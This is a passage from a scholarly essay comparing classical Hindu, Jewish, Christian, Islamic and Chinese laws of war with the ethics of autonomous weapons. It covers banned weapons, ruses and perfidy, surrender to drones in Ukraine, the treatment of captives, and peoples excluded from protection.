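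Armies kept buying crossbows despite the ban. Richard the Lionheart spread their use in France from about 1185 and died of a crossbow wound in 1199. Gregory IX issued the collection containing the ban in 1234, and in 1239 he accepted the service of a nobleman who brought forty knights and ten mounted crossbowmen. By 1314 the arsenal of Venice held 1,131 crossbows.

### Fire and poison in Islamic law

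According to a well-known hadith (a report of Muhammad's words or deeds), the Prophet ordered a raiding party to burn two men if it found them. Before the party left, he told it to kill them without fire instead, because only God punishes with fire. This reason concerns God's authority and would apply even if burning were painless. The argument that a machine has no standing to kill a person has the same form, but it would need much more support than this hadith provides.

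Jurists read the rule narrowly. eShaykh's *Islam and burning people as punishment* quotes a ruling by Ibn Qudama (died 1223) that soldiers may not burn an enemy they have already overpowered. He knew of no disagreement about this in his own day, although Abu Bakr had ordered the burning of apostates. He reported that most scholars allowed fire as a last resort against an enemy who was still fighting. The rule therefore protects captives more than it bans a weapon, and medieval Muslim armies kept specialist troops to throw burning naphtha.

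The Islamic schools of law differed on poison. Khalil ibn Ishaq's fourteenth-century handbook of the Maliki school forbids poisoned arrows, and commentators explain that the enemy might shoot them back. Al-Sarakhsi, of the Hanafi school, allowed soldiers to put blood, dung and poison into a besieged fortress's water. The enemy's conduct was not supposed to matter, but according to a post on an ICRC blog, jurists sometimes appealed to reciprocity when lifting a restriction on a weapon.

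The Maliki commentators' reason is prudential, and it may be the one most likely to persuade a defence ministry today. An army that sends out thousands of cheap autonomous drones must expect some to land intact, and an enemy could copy their software more easily than it could copy a poison.

The ban on poison lasted, at least on paper, and the Hague Regulations of 1899 included it. Watts attributes its success to the many objections people have to poison. It causes terrible suffering, works by stealth, resists treatment and lets the weak kill the strong. People objected to the crossbow mainly for the last reason, and it was too useful to give up. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) later applied the same analysis to machines that choose targets. He thought states were unlikely to agree on a specific treaty soon, chiefly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. If the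 crossbow is any guide, proof that they are effective will make agreement harder.

### Duke Xiang waits at the river

Some weapons were forbidden as deceptive, such as the hidden blades that Manu bans, but the traditions disagree about how much deception a fighter may use. The most famous Chinese case dates from 638 BCE, when Duke Xiang of Song met a larger army from the state of Chu at the Hong River. According to the *Zuo zhuan*, an early chronicle, his minister urged him to attack while the enemy were crossing, and again when they had crossed but not yet formed their ranks. The duke refused both times. Chu's army then formed up, routed his and killed his guards. The duke was wounded in the thigh and died the next year.

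The duke defended himself by saying that a gentleman does not wound a man twice, capture the grey-haired or attack an enemy who is not yet in line. His minister answered that anyone reluctant to wound a man twice would do better not to wound him at all. Chinese writers have argued about the duke ever since. The *Gongyang* commentary, a Confucian classic, compares him with the sage king Wen, while Mao Zedong ridiculed him in 1938. The *Sima fa* also has the ancients wait for the enemy to form ranks, as a sign of good faith, so the duke was not just an eccentric. Sunzi, however, calls war a way of deception and recommends attacking when half the enemy's army is across a river.

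The duke's soldiers suffered because of his courtesy. Every rule of fair fighting raises this problem, because a commander who gives up an advantage is usually risking other people's lives.

### Broken rules in the Mahabharata

The Mahabharata has the most elaborate rules of fair fight, and its heroes sometimes follow them even to their own disadvantage. When an opponent's horses rear and the man loses his footing, Arjuna does not shoot, to spare him the indignity. In the war at the centre of the epic, though, the rules break down in a clear sequence.

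Six warriors surround and kill Arjuna's young son Abhimanyu, who is fighting alone, and heavenly beings cry out that this is not dharma. Arjuna later shoots off Bhurishravas's arm while Bhurishravas is fighting someone else. When Bhurishravas protests, Arjuna asks what righteous man would applaud the killing of Abhimanyu. One of Arjuna's allies then kills Bhurishravas as he sits fasting to death. By the end of the war, Ashvatthaman justifies killing men in their sleep by reciting five such wrongs, including the deaths of Karna and of his own father, Drona.

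Balkaran and Dorn compare his speech to *tu quoque* ("you too"), a defence that international courts reject. The poets reject it too, but the code provides some basis for it. As the scholar Nick Allen summarizes the code, in a passage Balkaran and Dorn quote, a fighter who faces deceit should use deceit in return. A rule with that exception lasts only as long as each side believes the other is keeping it. This would be a serious weakness for autonomous weapons, because an army that finds a wrecked drone may be unable to tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

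### Ruses and perfidy

Modern law permits ruses and forbids perfidy. A ruse, such as a dummy tank, misleads the enemy about one's plans, strength or position. Perfidy abuses the enemy's trust in a legal protection, as when soldiers raise a white flag and then open fire. The distinction is practical, because soldiers who learn that white flags are tricks will shoot at people who really are surrendering.

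Muslim jurists limited the hadith "war is deceit", which resembles Sunzi's view of war. The thirteenth-century scholar al-Nawawi reported agreement that Muslims may deceive an enemy in war by any means that does not break a treaty or a promise of safety. Al-Shaybani ruled that raiders who cross a border by claiming to be the caliph's envoys may not then attack anyone. The killing of Ka'b ibn al-Ashraf, a hostile poet in Medina, in 624 is harder to judge. His killers won his confidence by pretending to be discontented with Muhammad. Later jurists argued that nobody had promised him safety, but a sceptic could say that a friendly visit implied such a promise.

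Aquinas allowed ambushes and secrecy but forbade lying to an enemy or breaking a promise to him. In the Hebrew Bible, Joshua captures the city of Ai by pretending to flee, yet keeps his oath to the Gibeonites even after learning that they tricked him into swearing it.

Hindu epics are stricter and condemn many ruses too. In the Ramayana, Rama shoots the monkey king Vali from hiding while Vali fights someone else. (Balkaran and Dorn misidentify the victim as Vali's brother Sugriva.) Vali calls this the act of a "vicious evildoer", and Balkaran and Dorn find Rama's defence feeble. Another character says that making oneself invisible in battle is "the way of thieves", which would rule out camouflage.

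The lie that made Drona lay down his weapons was not perfidy by the definition Balkaran and Dorn quote, although they count it as such. Yudhishthira cruelly let Drona believe that his son was dead, but he did not pretend that anyone was entitled to protection. A modern lawyer would more likely object to the killing that followed, if Drona was already out of the fight. The epic's rule about envoys is closer to the law on perfidy. When Duryodhana plans to seize Krishna, who has come to negotiate, his father tells him that an envoy does not deserve such treatment.

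Chinese military writing is the main exception. Nothing Sunzi says about deception rules out a false surrender. The historian Sima Qian tells with admiration how the general Tian Dan, besieged in 279 BCE, offered to surrender and then attacked the celebrating enemy by night with oxen whose tails he had set on fire. So the traditions mostly agree that promises to an enemy must be kept, but they don't agree that every trick involving a protected status is wrong. Watts adds that even modern lawyers find it hard to distinguish ruses from treachery.

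Machines make perfidy harder to identify. Suppose a crew paints a troop truck with a pattern that looks like noise to a person but that a drone's software classifies as an ambulance. The legal definition of perfidy involves leading an adversary to believe something, and here no person believes anything. The crew has not broken a promise either, so al-Nawawi and Aquinas give little help. This still seems to be perfidy, because the drone's owners would respond by making it less likely to spare vehicles it classifies as ambulances. A pattern that made the truck look like a rock would be camouflage rather than perfidy.

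### Which old reasons fit an autonomous weapon

Cruelty is the best reason for banning barbs, but it does not apply to autonomous weapons as such, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a program aimed it. Autonomous weapons are not inherently deceptive either, though someone could disguise one as a delivery drone. The threat to a warrior class does apply, since cheap drones can destroy expensive tanks, but it is a poor moral reason for a ban. People should therefore be suspicious when a well-armed state proposes to ban only cheap autonomous weapons.

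The epics' objection to indiscriminate weapons applies partly to autonomous ones. The epics describe divine weapons that can burn the whole world. Arjuna must not use them on an unfit target, or even on a fit one unless he is hard pressed. In the Ramayana, Rama stops his brother from using one to exterminate all the *rakshasas*, a race of demons, because of a single enemy. These passages support a ban on weapons that cannot be aimed at fighters alone, but they would not support banning an autonomous weapon that aimed better than a soldier.

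In a later scene, after the massacre, Ashvatthaman and Arjuna each release a divine weapon, and two sages ask them to call the weapons back. Arjuna can, but Ashvatthaman cannot, and he turns his against the unborn children of Arjuna's family. The poets present the power to recall such a weapon as a mark of a person fit to have it. The scene is a myth and should not be the basis for a treaty, but it is the closest these texts come to a rule against releasing a weapon one cannot stop. Such a rule would allow a weapon like the Phalanx gun, which its crew can switch off, but not a drone that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operator.

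The English synod that imposed penance on archers held them answerable for deaths they could not count or identify, and a person who launches a swarm of drones may be answerable in the same way. The synod did not tell archers to stop shooting, so its ruling is a precedent for assigning responsibility but not for banning a weapon.

### Killing without risk

Many people feel that it is dishonourable to kill a man who has no chance to strike back, and the feeling is old. Watts notes that ancient Greek societies often scorned the bow and the javelin, and agreed not to use them in some conflicts. In the Ramayana, the gods complain when Rama has to fight on foot against an enemy in a chariot.

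This objection is far too broad. An archer on a wall is safer than the swordsman below, and a gunner twenty kilometres away may be in no danger. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone to enemy fire. Remotely piloted drones already let a person kill from another continent. Anyone who accepts these but rejects autonomous weapons needs a reason other than the attacker's distance or safety.

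The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that soldiers may kill one another because each threatens the other. When one side runs no risk, he concluded, that justification disappears, and its use of force has to meet standards closer to those of policing. But a gunman who cannot reach the side operating a drone may still be about to shoot villagers or allied troops. Kahn's argument is strongest when the drone's side has nobody within the enemy's reach, and in that case it applies to remotely piloted drones as much as to autonomous ones.

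The philosopher Bradley Strawser drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Moral Predators* (2010). If a military task is justified, he argued, a commander who can do it without endangering his own people ought to. Duke Xiang's minister would have agreed. Keeping the fight fair is a hard reason to give a soldier's parents for his death, particularly if he was a conscript.

An archer at least chooses whom to shoot, while the owner of an autonomous weapon does not. A defender of the objection about risk might point to this difference. It is real, but it supports a separate objection about who makes the decision, which would apply just as well to a machine whose owner stood beside it under fire.

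The rule that like should fight like can still be applied without any of this. Taken literally, it would let autonomous weapons attack other unmanned machines, such as incoming missiles and drones, and forbid them to attack people. Those who care about honour could accept that limit, and so could those who care only about mistakes, since mistaking one missile for another usually does no great harm.

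## Surrender and the treatment of captives

The owners of an autonomous weapon that attacks people, and not only other machines, have to decide in advance what it should do when an enemy surrenders. Classical authors addressed three questions about surrender, though rarely in one place: whether a fighter must give quarter (spare an enemy who surrenders), what the victor may do to a captive, and how captivity ends. The traditions have fairly similar rules on quarter. Most of them also allowed the victor to keep captives as slaves for most of their history.

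### How late a man can surrender

Manu's law code has an unusually long list of opponents whom a warrior must not strike. Verses 7.91–93, as translated in the *Manusmriti*, name seventeen kinds. A few have surrendered: the man who joins his palms in supplication, the man who sits down, and the man who says "I am thine". Most have not, including men who are asleep, naked, frightened, grieving, busy with another opponent or running away. Modern law lets a soldier shoot a fleeing enemy, since he may return to fight. Manu forbids this but treats flight as shameful. A warrior killed while fleeing takes on all his master's sins, and his master gets whatever merit he had earned.

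Deuteronomy 20, in the translation on Sefaria, requires an Israelite army to offer terms to a distant town before attacking it. If the town opens its gates, its people live and owe forced labour. If it fights and loses, the army kills all the men and keeps the women, children and livestock. The offer does not extend to nearby Canaanite towns, where the army is to leave no one alive. The chapter makes no provision for a man who surrenders once the siege has begun. Similarly, by the custom of medieval European sieges, a town that held out until the attackers stormed it lost its claim to mercy.

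Muslim jurists handled surrender partly through *aman*, a promise of safety that even an ordinary soldier could give. In Malik's *Muwatta*, the caliph Umar hears that some of his men chase an enemy up a mountain, tell him in Persian not to be afraid, and kill him once they reach him. Umar threatens to behead anyone who does this. Malik did not think jurists should act on the threat, but he held that a gesture promising safety had the same force as speech.

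Xunzi's true king does not seize people who submit, and Sunzi wanted to take enemies alive if possible. The Strategy Bridge's *Interpreting Sun Tzu* quotes Lionel Giles's old translation, in which it is better to "recapture an army entire than to destroy it". Sunzi also advised a general to treat captured soldiers kindly and use them to strengthen his own side.

The traditions widely agree that an enemy who surrenders early enough should live, but they disagree about how late he can do so. A man who has been shooting for an hour and then raises his hands is safe under Manu's rule and under modern law, but no rule in Deuteronomy protects him.

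### Slaves, wives and ransoms

Three verses after his list of people to spare, Manu counts women, along with elephants and grain, among the goods that belong to whoever wins them. The next chapter, in the translation on IntraText, lists the war captive first among seven kinds of slave. The rules in the twelfth book of the Mahabharata are gentler. A victor should have a wounded enemy treated and let him go when he has healed. He may press a captive for a year to call himself a slave, but after that year the captive begins a new life whether or not he has said it, which seems to mean he goes free. A king who carried off a girl from a defeated enemy's house must also wait a year, ask whether she will marry, and send her home if she refuses.

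Deuteronomy 21:10–14 requires a soldier who wants to marry a captive to first let her mourn her father and mother in his house for a month. If he then changes his mind, he must release her and may not sell her. *Marrying a Beautiful Captive Woman* (Cohen and Farber 2020) points out that the law never addresses her consent and does nothing for captives whom no Israelite wanted to marry. The rabbis disliked the law, and the Talmud calls it a concession to the evil inclination. It compares such a marriage to eating a sickly animal that was properly slaughtered, which is at least better than eating one that died by itself.

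Western European Christians had largely stopped enslaving one another in war by the thirteenth century, and held captives for ransom instead. The English captured King John II of France at Poitiers in 1356 and later agreed a price of three million gold crowns. Honoré Bouvet, a monk who wrote a popular book on the laws of war in the 1380s, wrote that a captor must not kill his prisoner or demand so much that he ruined the man's family. Ransom gave captors a strong reason to keep knights alive but little reason to spare an archer. Protection from enslavement also depended on religion. Vitoria accepted that Christians did not enslave one another in war, but he thought they could enslave the women and children of Muslim enemies.

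Muslim jurists disagreed most openly about captives. Under Qur'an 47:4, believers must bind their captives once they have subdued the enemy, and then either free them out of generosity or ransom them. Some of the earliest jurists, including Hasan al-Basri (642–728), read these as the only options and prohibited execution. Most later jurists, from all four Sunni schools, let the ruler choose among executing captives, enslaving them, ransoming them and freeing them. Many of them relied on Qur'an 8:67, which they read as a rebuke to the Muslims for taking ransom after the battle of Badr in 624. Some held that a different verse had cancelled 47:4.

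The legal historian Lena Salaymeh examined the Prophet's battles and found only two clear cases of how he treated captured fighters. At Badr the Muslims ransomed most of about 70 prisoners, and at Hunayn in 630 they released their captives without ransom. Reports that Muhammad had two men executed at Badr conflict with other reports, including a description of one of the men lying dead on the battlefield. A few later jurists also cited the killing in 627 of the men of the Banu Qurayza, a Jewish tribe of Medina, but Salaymeh argues that this was an arbitrator's sentence for breaking a treaty and had little to do with prisoners of war.

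Salaymeh suspects that later jurists assumed execution was normal and read their sources to fit. Ibn Rushd, for instance, took the same Arabic verb to mean "kill" in Qur'an 8:67 and "subdue" in 47:4. Salaymeh calls her reconstruction a conjecture, and it could be wrong about what happened at Badr, but it still shows that the texts did not require later jurists to permit execution.

| Source | Who gets quarter | What the victor may do | How captivity ends |
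|---|---|---|---|
| Manu and the Mahabharata | Anyone who yields, and many who have not | Enslave | In the epic, after a year or once wounds heal |
| Deuteronomy 20–21 | Distant towns that accept terms | Exact forced labour, enslave, marry | Release of a woman her captor rejects |
| Hasan al-Basri | Captives | Hold | Release or ransom |
| Most later Sunni jurists | Anyone promised safety; otherwise the ruler decides | Execute, enslave | Release, ransom or exchange |
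| Medieval Christian custom | Mostly those who can pay | Hold for ransom | Payment |
| *Sima fa* | Men who do not resist | Treat the wounded | Sending the wounded home |
| Modern law | Anyone who clearly surrenders | Intern, with humane treatment | Release when active fighting ends |

Under the rules in these sources, victors could often enslave the captives they had to spare. Many authors considered slavery merciful because the alternative was death. It is therefore misleading to cite them as early supporters of the modern law on prisoners, although their rules against striking the helpless resemble it.

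### The surrender at Changping

The order in the *Sima fa* that protects men who do not resist also requires soldiers to give a wounded enemy medicine and send him home. Of the other texts compared here, only the epic may be as generous to the wounded. But what may have been the largest massacre of prisoners in the ancient world also took place in China.

In 260 BCE the state of Qin trapped the army of Zhao near Changping, in what is now Shanxi province. The trapped men ran out of food, and after 46 days their general died trying to break out. About 400,000 men then surrendered, according to the traditional count, which Wu defends in *A Study on the Battle of Changping*. Qin's commander, Bai Qi, killed almost all of them and let 240 of the youngest go. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century and a half later, says Bai Qi did this because he thought the men of Zhao were fickle and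 would cause trouble if he left them alive.

The modern historians Derk Bodde and Mark Edward Lewis doubt the numbers. Bodde found it unreasonable that Zhao should lose 50,000 men in five or six months of fighting and then 400,000 at the end. Wu replies that armies of the period counted cooks, grooms and porters as soldiers. If that is right, the figure of 400,000 is easier to believe, but the massacre looks even worse because many of the dead would never have carried a weapon.

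Xunzi's chapter on warfare is a debate held before the king of Zhao who lost the army at Changping. Scholars cannot date the debate exactly. If it took place after the battle, Xunzi was telling the king that a true king's army spares those who submit, after most families in the kingdom had lost someone who had submitted.

Sima Qian's account of the massacre at Changping is also some evidence for the norm against killing soldiers who surrender. In his telling, when the king of Qin later ordered the general Bai Qi to kill himself, Bai Qi asked what crime he had committed against Heaven. He then said that he deserved to die because he had tricked and buried the men who surrendered at Changping. Sima Qian may have invented the speech, but he expected his readers to find it fitting.

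The case counts more strongly against the prudential argument for quarter, on which Sunzi relied. Zhao's capital did hold out against Qin in the next campaign, perhaps partly because its defenders knew that Qin had killed prisoners who surrendered. But by 221 BCE Qin had conquered every rival state. A commander who spares prisoners only because it helps him win may decide, as Bai Qi did, that killing them would help him more.

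### How the traditions came to reject enslavement

A few early writers condemned slavery itself. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, attacked slave-owning in a sermon around 380, but hardly anyone followed him. Wider change came much later and in different ways.

In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to conquer Muslims and pagans and reduce them to perpetual servitude. Paul III forbade the enslavement of the peoples of the Americas in 1537, Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839, and Leo XIII condemned slavery in 1888, the year Brazil abolished it. Pope Leo XIV gave the Catholic Church's own account of this record in paragraph 176 of *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical, which also deals with artificial intelligence. He apologised for the Holy See's part in legitimising slavery and its failure over centuries to condemn it, and called the record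 a "wound in Christian memory". Winfield and Santalucia (2026) explain in *Pope Leo XIV makes historic apology for Holy See's own role* that earlier popes had apologised for Christians who took part in the Atlantic slave trade, but none had publicly acknowledged that popes had explicitly authorised rulers to enslave people.

Ahmad Bey, the Muslim ruler of Tunis, abolished slavery in 1846 with the support of senior jurists. He argued in part that traders had enslaved many people unlawfully. In India, the reformer Sayyid Ahmad Khan argued that Qur'an 47:4 had already ended the enslavement of captives, because it allowed only release or ransom. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981. When Islamic State enslaved Yazidi women in 2014 and cited classical rulings, more than 120 Muslim scholars replied in an open letter that Muslims had since agreed to abolish slavery and that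 Islam forbade its return.

Jews had no state, and so no war captives of their own, when the question of slavery became urgent. In 1861, two American rabbis debated whether the Bible permits it. Morris Raphall of New York preached that it does. David Einhorn of Baltimore, who hated slavery, answered that the Bible could not justify it, whatever individual biblical laws allowed, because the Bible begins with human beings made in the image of God.

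The abolition of slavery in Asia owed more to legislation than to any famous rereading of a text. A British act of 1843 stopped Indian courts from enforcing slavery, and India's 1950 constitution outlawed forced labour. Siam completed abolition in 1905, and Qing China abolished slavery in 1910. Early Buddhist texts tell lay people not to trade in human beings, but monasteries in Sri Lanka had still owned slaves.

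### Whether the authority is in the texts or their revision

The traditions' agreement on how to treat captives is therefore partly recent. Their classical texts mostly share a position that followers now reject, which makes it harder to base a new rule on agreement among those texts.

One reply is that the texts still supply the authority. Reformers usually said they were recovering an older teaching, and sometimes that claim was plausible. Sayyid Ahmad Khan's reading of 47:4 is close to that of Hasan al-Basri more than a thousand years earlier. Abul A'la Maududi, a founder of modern political Islam and a critic of Western law, also took the verse as a general rule against killing prisoners, in a commentary that Alim reproduces. But he also took it to mean that Muslims should not begin taking captives until they had crushed the enemy, so his rule protects prisoners better than it protects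 people trying to surrender. Al-Dawoody, in a post for the ICRC (2021), appeals to a classical maxim that a ruling evolves with its effective cause. He concludes that Islamic law today should forbid killing prisoners, a revision that, if he is right, itself follows a classical method.

The other reply is that later revision, rather than the texts themselves, explains the change. Jurists in 1900 had the same verses as jurists in 1100. In between, people changed their minds about slavery, economies came to depend on it less, and the British navy put pressure on governments that allowed it. Raphall was wrong about slavery even though he may well have been right about what the Bible permits. The papal apology also supports this reply, because in it the pope conceded that an authority can have the right texts and misread them for centuries.

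For enslavement, the second reply seems nearer the truth. Most Catholics, Jews, Muslims and Hindus would still reject slavery if a scholar proved that their scriptures allow it, so they probably don't rely on scripture for that view. But a tradition's own texts affect whether its members can see a change as theirs or only as something foreigners imposed. Einhorn's argument from the image of God let his congregation see the rejection of slavery as their own, which a British statute could not have done. The old texts can be relied on more for quarter, since the rule about the man who says "I am thine" has needed very little revision.

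A rule on autonomous weapons would be new, as the rejection of slavery once was. If a revised rule can carry authority, a considered judgment by living bishops, rabbis or muftis could count for as much as a line in al-Shaybani, provided other believers accept it. But later generations can also undo a revision, as Islamic State tried to do with the rejection of slavery.

Al-Dawoody argues that because Islam requires Muslims to keep their treaties, the Third Geneva Convention, which protects prisoners of war, binds them whatever the classical jurists thought about executing captives. This is a strong argument about prisoners, but it doesn't apply to autonomous weapons until there is a treaty on them.

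### How a sensor would recognise surrender

Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. Someone who wants to surrender must express that intention clearly, and anyone who commits a hostile act or tries to escape loses the protection. Article 40 forbids an army to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors.

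It is unclear what a machine "should" recognise. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away does nothing wrong if a man inside raises his hands a second before the shell lands, because the gunner could not have known. The owner of an autonomous drone has a weaker claim to that excuse, because the drone's camera may show the raised hands for several seconds while its software classifies the man as a target. The drone is more like a soldier who sees a white flag but has never learned what it means, and whoever sent that soldier out untrained is at least partly to blame.

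Manu's list is a useful test of what such a weapon would need to detect. A camera can detect joined palms, a man sitting down or a rifle on the ground. To recognize the words "I am thine", the weapon would need a microphone and a knowledge of languages. A man lying still may be asleep, wounded, dead or taking aim. No sensor can detect fear or grief, although modern law does not protect people for either. Signs of surrender are also conventions, and people who don't share them can misunderstand one another badly. Even a white cloth, the most familiar sign, is unreliable when viewed through a thermal camera, because the camera registers heat and the cloth can look much like any other.

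When a weapon checks for surrender matters as much as how accurately it does so. Suppose a drone starts its dive 150 metres from a man and flies at 30 metres a second, so it reaches him in five seconds. If its software classifies him only once, at the start, he can surrender at any point during the dive and still be killed. If it keeps checking and can turn away until the last second, surrendering in the first four seconds can still save him. Engineers choose between these designs, and repeated checking takes more computing power and may reduce accuracy.

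A weapon that breaks off its attack whenever it detects raised hands is also easy to exploit. Soldiers could raise their hands each time a drone appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. Using a false surrender to kill someone is perfidy, but using one to send a drone away is harder to classify. The weapon could instead circle and watch, and attack only if the soldier returned to the fight. It would then need enough battery to wait, and the ability to distinguish a soldier who is escaping from one who is walking towards the enemy with his hands on his head.

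### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

People have surrendered to unmanned machines since at least 1991, when Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an American battleship's small drone. 404 Media notes that plenty of footage from Ukraine shows Russian soldiers surrendering to flying drones. Ukrainian drone units brought about more than 100 surrenders in the winter of 2025–26, according to United24 Media. In one case, five men surrendered after a drone broadcast a warning to lay down their weapons.

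Ground robots came later, in July 2025, when Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that its flying drones and explosive ground robots had forced Russian soldiers to give up a fortified position in the Kharkiv region. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* relies on the brigade's account, in which infantry came in only after the surrender. RBC-Ukraine reports that the men surrendered as another robot approached their ruined dugout, and that drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines. Charter 97's *For The First Time In The History Of Wars, The AFU Robots* (2025) retells what the Ukrainian military told the Washington Post, that two soldiers surrendered.

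In January 2026 three Russians took off their gear and lay down in front of a Droid TW-7.62, a tracked or wheeled robot with a machine gun.

Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* calls the machine autonomous, but United24 Media reports that soldiers of the 3rd Assault Brigade were operating it. The difference matters because an operator who sees men lying on the ground can stop shooting. According to Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026), President Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that unmanned systems alone had captured a Russian position, whose defenders surrendered to the machines. DroneXL (2026) adds that nobody has independently verified his claim.

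These cases show that frightened soldiers can communicate surrender to a machine's human operator, but not that software can recognise surrender unaided. Almost all the accounts also come from the captors, who have good reason to publish successful surrenders and none to publish the ones their drones missed. Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* reports that one Ukrainian maker of ground robots had not expected soldiers to surrender to its machines, so it cannot have designed them with surrender in mind.

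Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) describes soldiers who surrendered under machine-gun fire near Huliaipole without realising that a robot was shooting at them. Their ignorance probably helped them, because a soldier who knows he is facing an autonomous weapon has to guess whether it can recognise raised hands as surrender. If he guesses that it can't, he may as well keep fighting.

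Umar's soldiers promised safety to a man on a mountain and then broke the promise. A drone that broadcasts an offer of safety raises the same problem. Malik held that a gesture is as binding as speech, so using a drone to beckon men forward would also count as a promise. Whoever sends the drone has given his word through it. If another of his weapons kills the men on their way across because nobody relayed the promise to it, he has broken his word, even if he never meant to deceive them.

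### Taking prisoners without troops

In every Ukrainian case with a reported ending, people took custody of the prisoners. Near Huliaipole, those people were just behind the robot. In other cases, drone operators watched and directed the prisoners until troops could meet them. When a weapon operates far from its own side, nobody is there to take custody of a prisoner.

Some armed forces have treated an aircraft's inability to take prisoners as a reason to keep shooting. In February 2007 the crew of an American helicopter in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. According to a military log that WikiLeaks later published, a lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed the two men. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I does not support that advice, because it protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, whether or not the attacker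 can land.

Commanders have sometimes held more prisoners than they could safely guard or feed. At Agincourt in 1415, Henry V of England feared a new French attack while his small army was guarding large numbers of captives, and he ordered his men to kill them. According to Al-Dawoody, Saladin released the prisoners he had taken at Jerusalem in 1187 because he could not feed them all. Today, Article 41 of Additional Protocol I requires an army to release prisoners if unusual conditions of combat prevent it from evacuating them, and to take feasible precautions for their safety.

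A weapon without troops could therefore comply by breaking off the attack, since that doesn't require capturing, feeding or holding the man. He may fight again, which would put soldiers on the drone's side at risk, but governments accepted the same risk in the existing rule for patrols behind enemy lines. At a minimum, any weapon that attacks people should stop when someone may be surrendering and refer the decision to a person. If it has lost contact with its operator, it should leave.

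### Mercy beyond duty

Several texts praise captors who did more than they had to. The ICRC's *GCIII Commentary* (2021) collects Buddhist examples. Sakka, the king of the gods, listens patiently while a bound, defeated enemy insults him, and explains that patience is greatest when the strong show it to the weak. In a story of the Buddha's earlier lives, a warhorse that has just won a war for its master persuades him to spare seven captured kings. The philosopher Nagarjuna told a king to give prisoners barbers, baths and medicine, though he was writing about criminals. Salaymeh quotes a captive at Badr who remembered that his guards gave him their bread and ate the dates themselves.

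Engineers could program some of this. They could make a weapon more lenient than the law requires, for instance by having it spare every man who runs away, as Manu wanted. It would do so every time, even the day after the enemy had killed its operator's friends. That reliability is probably worth more to the man running away than a small chance of facing an exceptionally merciful soldier.

The mercy these texts admire is harder to reproduce because it involves giving something up. Sakka forgoes revenge he could take for an insult, and the guards at Badr gave up food they wanted. A drone gives up nothing when it turns away. If it spares someone because its designers wrote a rule requiring it to, any mercy belongs to the people who chose the rule. Their mercy can still be real, since a minister who orders drones to spare fleeing soldiers gives up an advantage the law allows, much as a king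 does when he declares an amnesty.

In cases nobody foresaw, a soldier on the spot might show more mercy than his orders require, and this would be lost if an autonomous weapon took his place. How much would be lost depends on how often soldiers do this, and the record is mixed. When Henry V ordered the prisoners killed at Agincourt, many of the captors hung back, and he had to assign the killing to 200 archers. Historians usually explain the captors' reluctance by the ransoms they stood to lose. Even a selfish motive like this can lead soldiers to spare prisoners, but a machine would not have it.

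## Enemies left outside the rules

Two traditions can agree that soldiers must spare children but disagree about whose children. Many of the rules on bystanders, weapons and captives protect only some people, and the traditions differ more on who is protected than on the rules themselves. These limits also matter more to the people affected, because even a humane rule does nothing for those it excludes.

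### The nations to be destroyed

Deuteronomy 20:16–18 orders the Israelites to leave nothing alive in the towns of six named peoples of Canaan, so that those peoples cannot teach Israel to worship other gods. *Deuteronomy’s Herem Law* (2022) calls this requirement unique even among the harsh practices known from ancient Near Eastern warfare. Deuteronomy also commands Israel to blot out the memory of Amalek, a people who had attacked the stragglers at the back of Israel's column. In 1 Samuel 15, the prophet Samuel takes this command to include killing infants, and King Saul loses God's favour after sparing the Amalekite king and some of the animals.

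The rabbis could not remove verses from the Torah, but they found ways to stop people acting on them. *From Bad Example to Good Advice* (Capelli, 2022) links this effort to the failed revolts against Rome of 66–73 and 132–135 CE, after which Jews had no army and their leaders had good reason to discourage another uprising. The Mishnah's chapter on war comments on the opening verses of Deuteronomy 20 but leaves out the command to exterminate. The rabbis also kept the books of Maccabees, which celebrate a Jewish holy war, out of their Bible.

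*Waging War Against the Canaanites*, an essay from the Israeli religious college Yeshivat Har Etzion, explains that the wording of Deuteronomy leaves it unclear whether an army must offer peace to a Canaanite town. Maimonides ruled that it must, and that even Amalek should get an offer. He adds in *Mishneh Torah, Kings and Wars 6* (translation on Sefaria) that Joshua sent the Canaanites three letters, inviting them to flee, make peace or fight. A people that accepted peace had to pay tribute, accept a humble status and keep seven basic laws that the rabbis thought bound all humanity. If it refused, the army had to kill everyone. Another essay from Yeshivat Har Etzion (2023) defends Maimonides from inside the tradition. Its argument is that Proverbs describes all the Torah's paths as peace, so a reader may use the rest of the Bible to decide between two possible meanings of a passage.

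Another approach was to deny that the condemned peoples still existed. In *Mishnayos Yadayim Perek 4 Mishnah 4*, an Ammonite convert named Judah asks whether he may join the congregation, which Deuteronomy forbids to Ammonites. Rabbi Joshua says he may, because the Assyrian king Sennacherib had long ago mixed up all the nations. The case did not concern war, but later authorities applied the same reasoning to the Canaanites. *The Ethics of the Case of Amalek* (Kimelman, 2014) reports that it was also applied to Amalek. Maimonides likewise writes in *Mishneh Torah, Kings and Wars 5* (Sefaria) that the memory of the seven nations has already perished.

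This reasoning protects people only if the seven nations no longer exist. In *Positive Commandment 187*, from an earlier work, Maimonides insists that the command to kill them holds for all time, but that no one is left for it to apply to. If someone found a surviving Canaanite, it would apply again.

Kimelman gives a moral reason instead. He argues that Samuel's order was an exception even within the Bible. When David later pursues Amalekite raiders, he rescues their captives, and nobody reproaches him for taking the herds or for the 400 young men who escape on camels. In the Talmud, Saul protests that even if the men of Amalek were guilty, the children were not. In Kimelman's view, Amalek gradually became a name for a kind of cruelty, so only people who act with that cruelty count as Amalek.

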